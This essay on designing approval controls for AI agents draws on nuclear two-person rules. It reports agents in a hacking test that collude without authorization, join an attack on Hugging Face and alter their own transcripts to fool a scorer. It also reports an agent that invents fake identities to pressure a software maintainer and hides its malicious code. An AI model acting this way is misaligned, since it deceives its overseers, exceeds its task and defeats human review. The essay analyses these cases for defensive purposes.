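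An approval rule can do little when AI agents act without asking for approval, because reviewers have no chance to refuse. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of AI agents and some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, not to gain power.

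Power can also change hands without any forbidden act. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a path on which institutions keep handing important decisions to AI until people cannot realistically take them back. They give no probability for this path, and they stress that delegation alone does not lead there, since people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the system. Two officials could properly approve each transfer without noticing how much authority they had given away in total. A government could ask them to show, before each new transfer, that staff could still do the work without the AI, but it would then have to keep paying and training people for work they rarely did.

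In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building the check into machines to close as many routes as possible. A drone, laboratory device or computer chip would act only if it received the right signatures or a mathematical proof that the action obeyed its rules. Further rules, such as a required vote, would govern changes to those rules. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to the chips that run AI.

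This amounts to a PAL for many other kinds of machine, with the same advantage that the check works wherever the command comes from. But even a lock that works perfectly can protect nothing if its owners make it easy to bypass. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves cite the all-zeros Minuteman code, which they treat as fact although the Air Force denies it.

They also claim that only their approach can guarantee control of very capable AI. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda based on interviews with more than 20 leaders and specialists. They recommend mathematical proofs for the parts of a system that engineers can define precisely, and accept that some risks will remain. That seems right, because even a proof that a switch opens only after two valid signatures could not establish that the signers understood the request.

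### Keys in human hands

An AI that handled a Minuteman crew's messages could not open the safe or turn the launch switches itself, so the launch centre meets the condition on keys well. Whether headquarters meets it is harder to judge, because software has managed the PAL codes there since 2001.

In most companies, an approval is a click or a digital signature from an ordinary computer. It shows that a password or key was used, but not that a person was there. An AI agent working on the same machines may find those keys. During the attack on Hugging Face, for example, the agents used credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet.

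Gekker and colleagues propose giving each agent a temporary identity with only the permissions its task requires, instead of all the permissions of the person it works for. An approver's key could also stay on a separate device that signs only when someone presses a button. These devices would cost little, but an approver who left one at home could not approve anything. The company would also need a strict procedure for replacing lost devices, because a lax one would make it easy for an impostor to become an approver.

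### What the approvers see

A missile crew can check that an order is authentic, but it cannot see the reasons for it. Nuclear practice therefore only partly meets the condition that the people authorizing an action can see what they are approving, and it leaves the reasons for the people at the top to judge.

People who supervise an AI agent may see even less directly, because the agent may write the request, summarize the evidence and produce the record of its own work. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found clear signs that agents had altered parts of these records in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (about 7%). The alterations it found were small tests, though more careful ones might have escaped notice. In the cases METR saw, the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving an automated scorer, never a person, but a human reviewer who relied on the same record could still have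 been misled.

Approvers therefore need some information that the AI cannot change. At a power station, that could be a separate gauge or a call to someone at the site. This is harder with software, where the proposed change may be thousands of lines long. Gekker and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a short summary, with the details below it and a way to check one against the other. But each check takes time, and a reviewer who skips one is relying on the AI's description again.

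### Two AI reviewers, one mistake

A company that cannot find enough human reviewers might have one AI agent check another's work. Gekker and colleagues argue that this is a weaker safeguard than having one person check another. A second person is useful because he has different knowledge and makes mostly different mistakes. Two AI agents trained on similar data probably share blind spots, and the same misleading input may deceive both. Gekker and colleagues therefore advise against relying mainly on review between agents, and prefer human review, limits enforced by hardware, or mathematical proof.

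The agenda discloses that some of its contributors work for companies that sell security testing or tools for monitoring agents, so they may profit if others follow its advice. It also makes an argument about shared mistakes without measuring them, though other researchers have.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On a larger leaderboard the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. A buyer who chose the two best models might therefore get two reviewers with unusually similar weaknesses.

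*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong, including one on which they all gave the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs in a small, exploratory comparison that models from different companies share errors even when they answer confidently. It warns against treating their agreement as evidence that they are right. Flawed questions may explain some of these results, since a sensible answer counts as wrong when the answer key is faulty.

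Mixing different models makes shared errors less common but doesn't eliminate them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how similar 38 models were by how well their written answers compressed together, since texts that share patterns compress better together. They then scored how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten other tests, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means as often as possible. The average was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, about half as high. Comparing the meaning of the answers predicted shared errors much less well, because the most and least similar pairs by that measure scored almost the same.

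None of these figures measures how often two AI reviewers would both approve a dangerous command, because the tests were mostly exam questions. The earlier formula for common causes illustrates how much shared blind spots could matter. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of dangerous commands. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss 1%. If half of each reviewer's misses came from shared blind spots, both would miss about 5%. Choosing more varied models might reduce the shared portion to a quarter, and both would then miss about 3%.

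People share blind spots too, as Citibank's three reviewers did, and these studies do not test people and models on the same approval task. In the closest comparison, which Kim and colleagues quote, Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers on creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

The Hugging Face incident also raises doubt about whether AI agents would report one another. METR looked at 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack and found that over 90% quickly joined it. In their written reasoning, the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, but also showed a general inclination to help their "peers". One agent called the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage quoted on the forum LessWrong in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

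The 90% overstates how readily AI agents in general would join such an attack. These 533 were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started, they were already communicating without authorization, and nobody had told them to act as reviewers. Still, the two-person rule assumes that a disloyal officer will struggle to find an accomplice, and here hundreds of agents found one another within days.

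An AI reviewer that can only refuse commands is still useful, because it can read every command without getting tired. A company that adds it alongside two human approvers, and gives it no other access, creates no new way to misuse the system. However, managers may come to trust it and remove one of the people, or the people may become less attentive. The company also has to pay for the reviewer and deal with the sound commands it wrongly blocks. If the company wants varied reviewers, it may have to accept one that is less accurate than the market leader.

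### Too little time, too much trust

Nuclear planners coped with the lack of time by giving launch crews almost nothing to decide. The decision falls to the president, who may have only minutes to make it, so nuclear practice fails to allow enough time where judgement matters most.

AI agents leave reviewers short of time mainly because they make so many requests. Reviewers who face thousands a day will start approving them unread, which Gekker and colleagues regard as a risk to the whole approval system. Reid and colleagues also warn that agents can overwhelm human oversight before people can step in.

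METR's inquiry shows how much work it can take to understand what AI agents have done. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with more than a thousand extremely long transcripts. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. One automated search for altered records missed several cases, including an alteration by the agent that had started the main message board. The investigators were specialists studying an attack that was already over, while an approver might have two minutes to evaluate a request.

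People who cannot read the evidence have to trust some machine's account of it, and they tend to trust a machine too much when it is nearly always right. Suppose that a reviewer sees 20 risky requests a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous. On average, the first dangerous one arrives after 500 days. Until then, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it spends less time and has the same perfect record as one who studies every request.

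A company could tell careful reviewers from careless ones by planting requests that reviewers ought to refuse. With one planted request a day, a careless reviewer would be caught on the first morning. The requests must be realistic, and the system must be unable to carry them out even if someone approves them. They add about 5% to the reviewers' work. Reviewers might still learn to recognize them, just as guards at nuclear sites know when a mock attack is under way.

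### Pressure on the person who can refuse

A second person can be frightened or flattered into cooperating, which is one reason to require a code lock as well. Nuclear practice protects some human refusals better than others. A missile officer can block his own centre's launch vote by keeping his hands off the switches, however hard his partner argues. But the Air Force trains him to carry out valid orders, and Major Hering lost his career after asking how he could question one.

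An AI could pressure approvers by arguing with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 7,000 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else. AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity.

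The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was only about as persuasive as the debaters who had received extra coaching, who achieved the best human results in the study.

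Changing someone's opinion of a policy is much easier than getting a trained officer to break a rule. The AI's advantage was also slightly smaller with people who already knew more about the subject. The study is therefore weak evidence that an AI could persuade two approvers to authorize something disastrous. It is still good evidence that approvers should not have long text conversations with the system whose request they are judging.

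A real attempt by an AI agent to pressure an approver became public in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, was testing agents' hacking skills with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent, built on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, that tried to add malicious code to a public software project. The agent invented several people to press the project's maintainer, who approves changes, to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to accept the code.

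One careful person was enough in that case. But AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that security specialists responded by warning against approval processes that rely on one person's judgement.

A second maintainer would have given the project another chance to refuse, provided that this was a real person whom the first maintainer knew. If the project had counted any two accounts as two people, one of the agent's fake accounts might have given the second approval. The same campaign could have worked on both maintainers, especially if each believed the other was already convinced.

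AISI warns against reading too much into the incident. It found unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs, almost all of them by one model, under conditions ordinary users do not have. It also cannot say to what extent the agent thought the real internet was part of a fictional exercise.

### What refusal, isolation and delay cost

Refusing by default makes pressure on the approvers less effective. Nothing happens unless both actively agree, so an agent gains nothing by confusing them or making them unavailable. The Minuteman timer instead allows a launch by default, so that a last surviving crew can still act. A company that refuses by default will also sometimes need an action when nobody is there to approve it.

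Cautious approvers will also turn down sound requests. If two reviewers each independently refuse 2% of them, and the company makes 20 a day, the reviewers will block about 290 a year. Most will only need resubmitting, but some will be for urgent repairs. Managers may then pressure reviewers to be more lenient.

Approvers can also work offline, in a room or over a telephone line that the AI cannot reach, with keys on devices that never connect to its network. This protects the keys and prevents the AI from arguing with the approvers. A short, fixed request form would also remove the advantage in speed and length that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. But offline approvers still rely on the facts supplied on the form, so they also need a second source.

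The main drawback of offline meetings is the time they take. If each took half an hour, a company with 20 risky requests a day would need ten hours of meetings daily. It could reserve them for a few decisions, such as loosening an agent's permissions or copying a model's weights.

Delay suits actions that nobody can undo. A company could hold such a command for 24 hours after approval and let any of several people cancel it. For reversible actions, Gekker and colleagues suggest letting the agent go ahead provisionally and having the system restore the earlier state if a reviewer later refuses, so reviewers wouldn't have to answer immediately. Someone would still have to decide which actions are reversible and how much damage the company would accept before reversing them.

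A waiting period also helps only if someone uses it to check for problems. During the attack on Hugging Face, the agents exchanged messages for more than two days before the attack sped up, but OpenAI did not intervene. A company that imposed a one-day delay would need staff whose job was to examine pending commands, including at weekends.

Armed forces have the least room for delay. A government that expects to lose its missiles within half an hour will not wait a day to fire them, unless it has rebuilt its forces to survive an attack, as Blair proposed.
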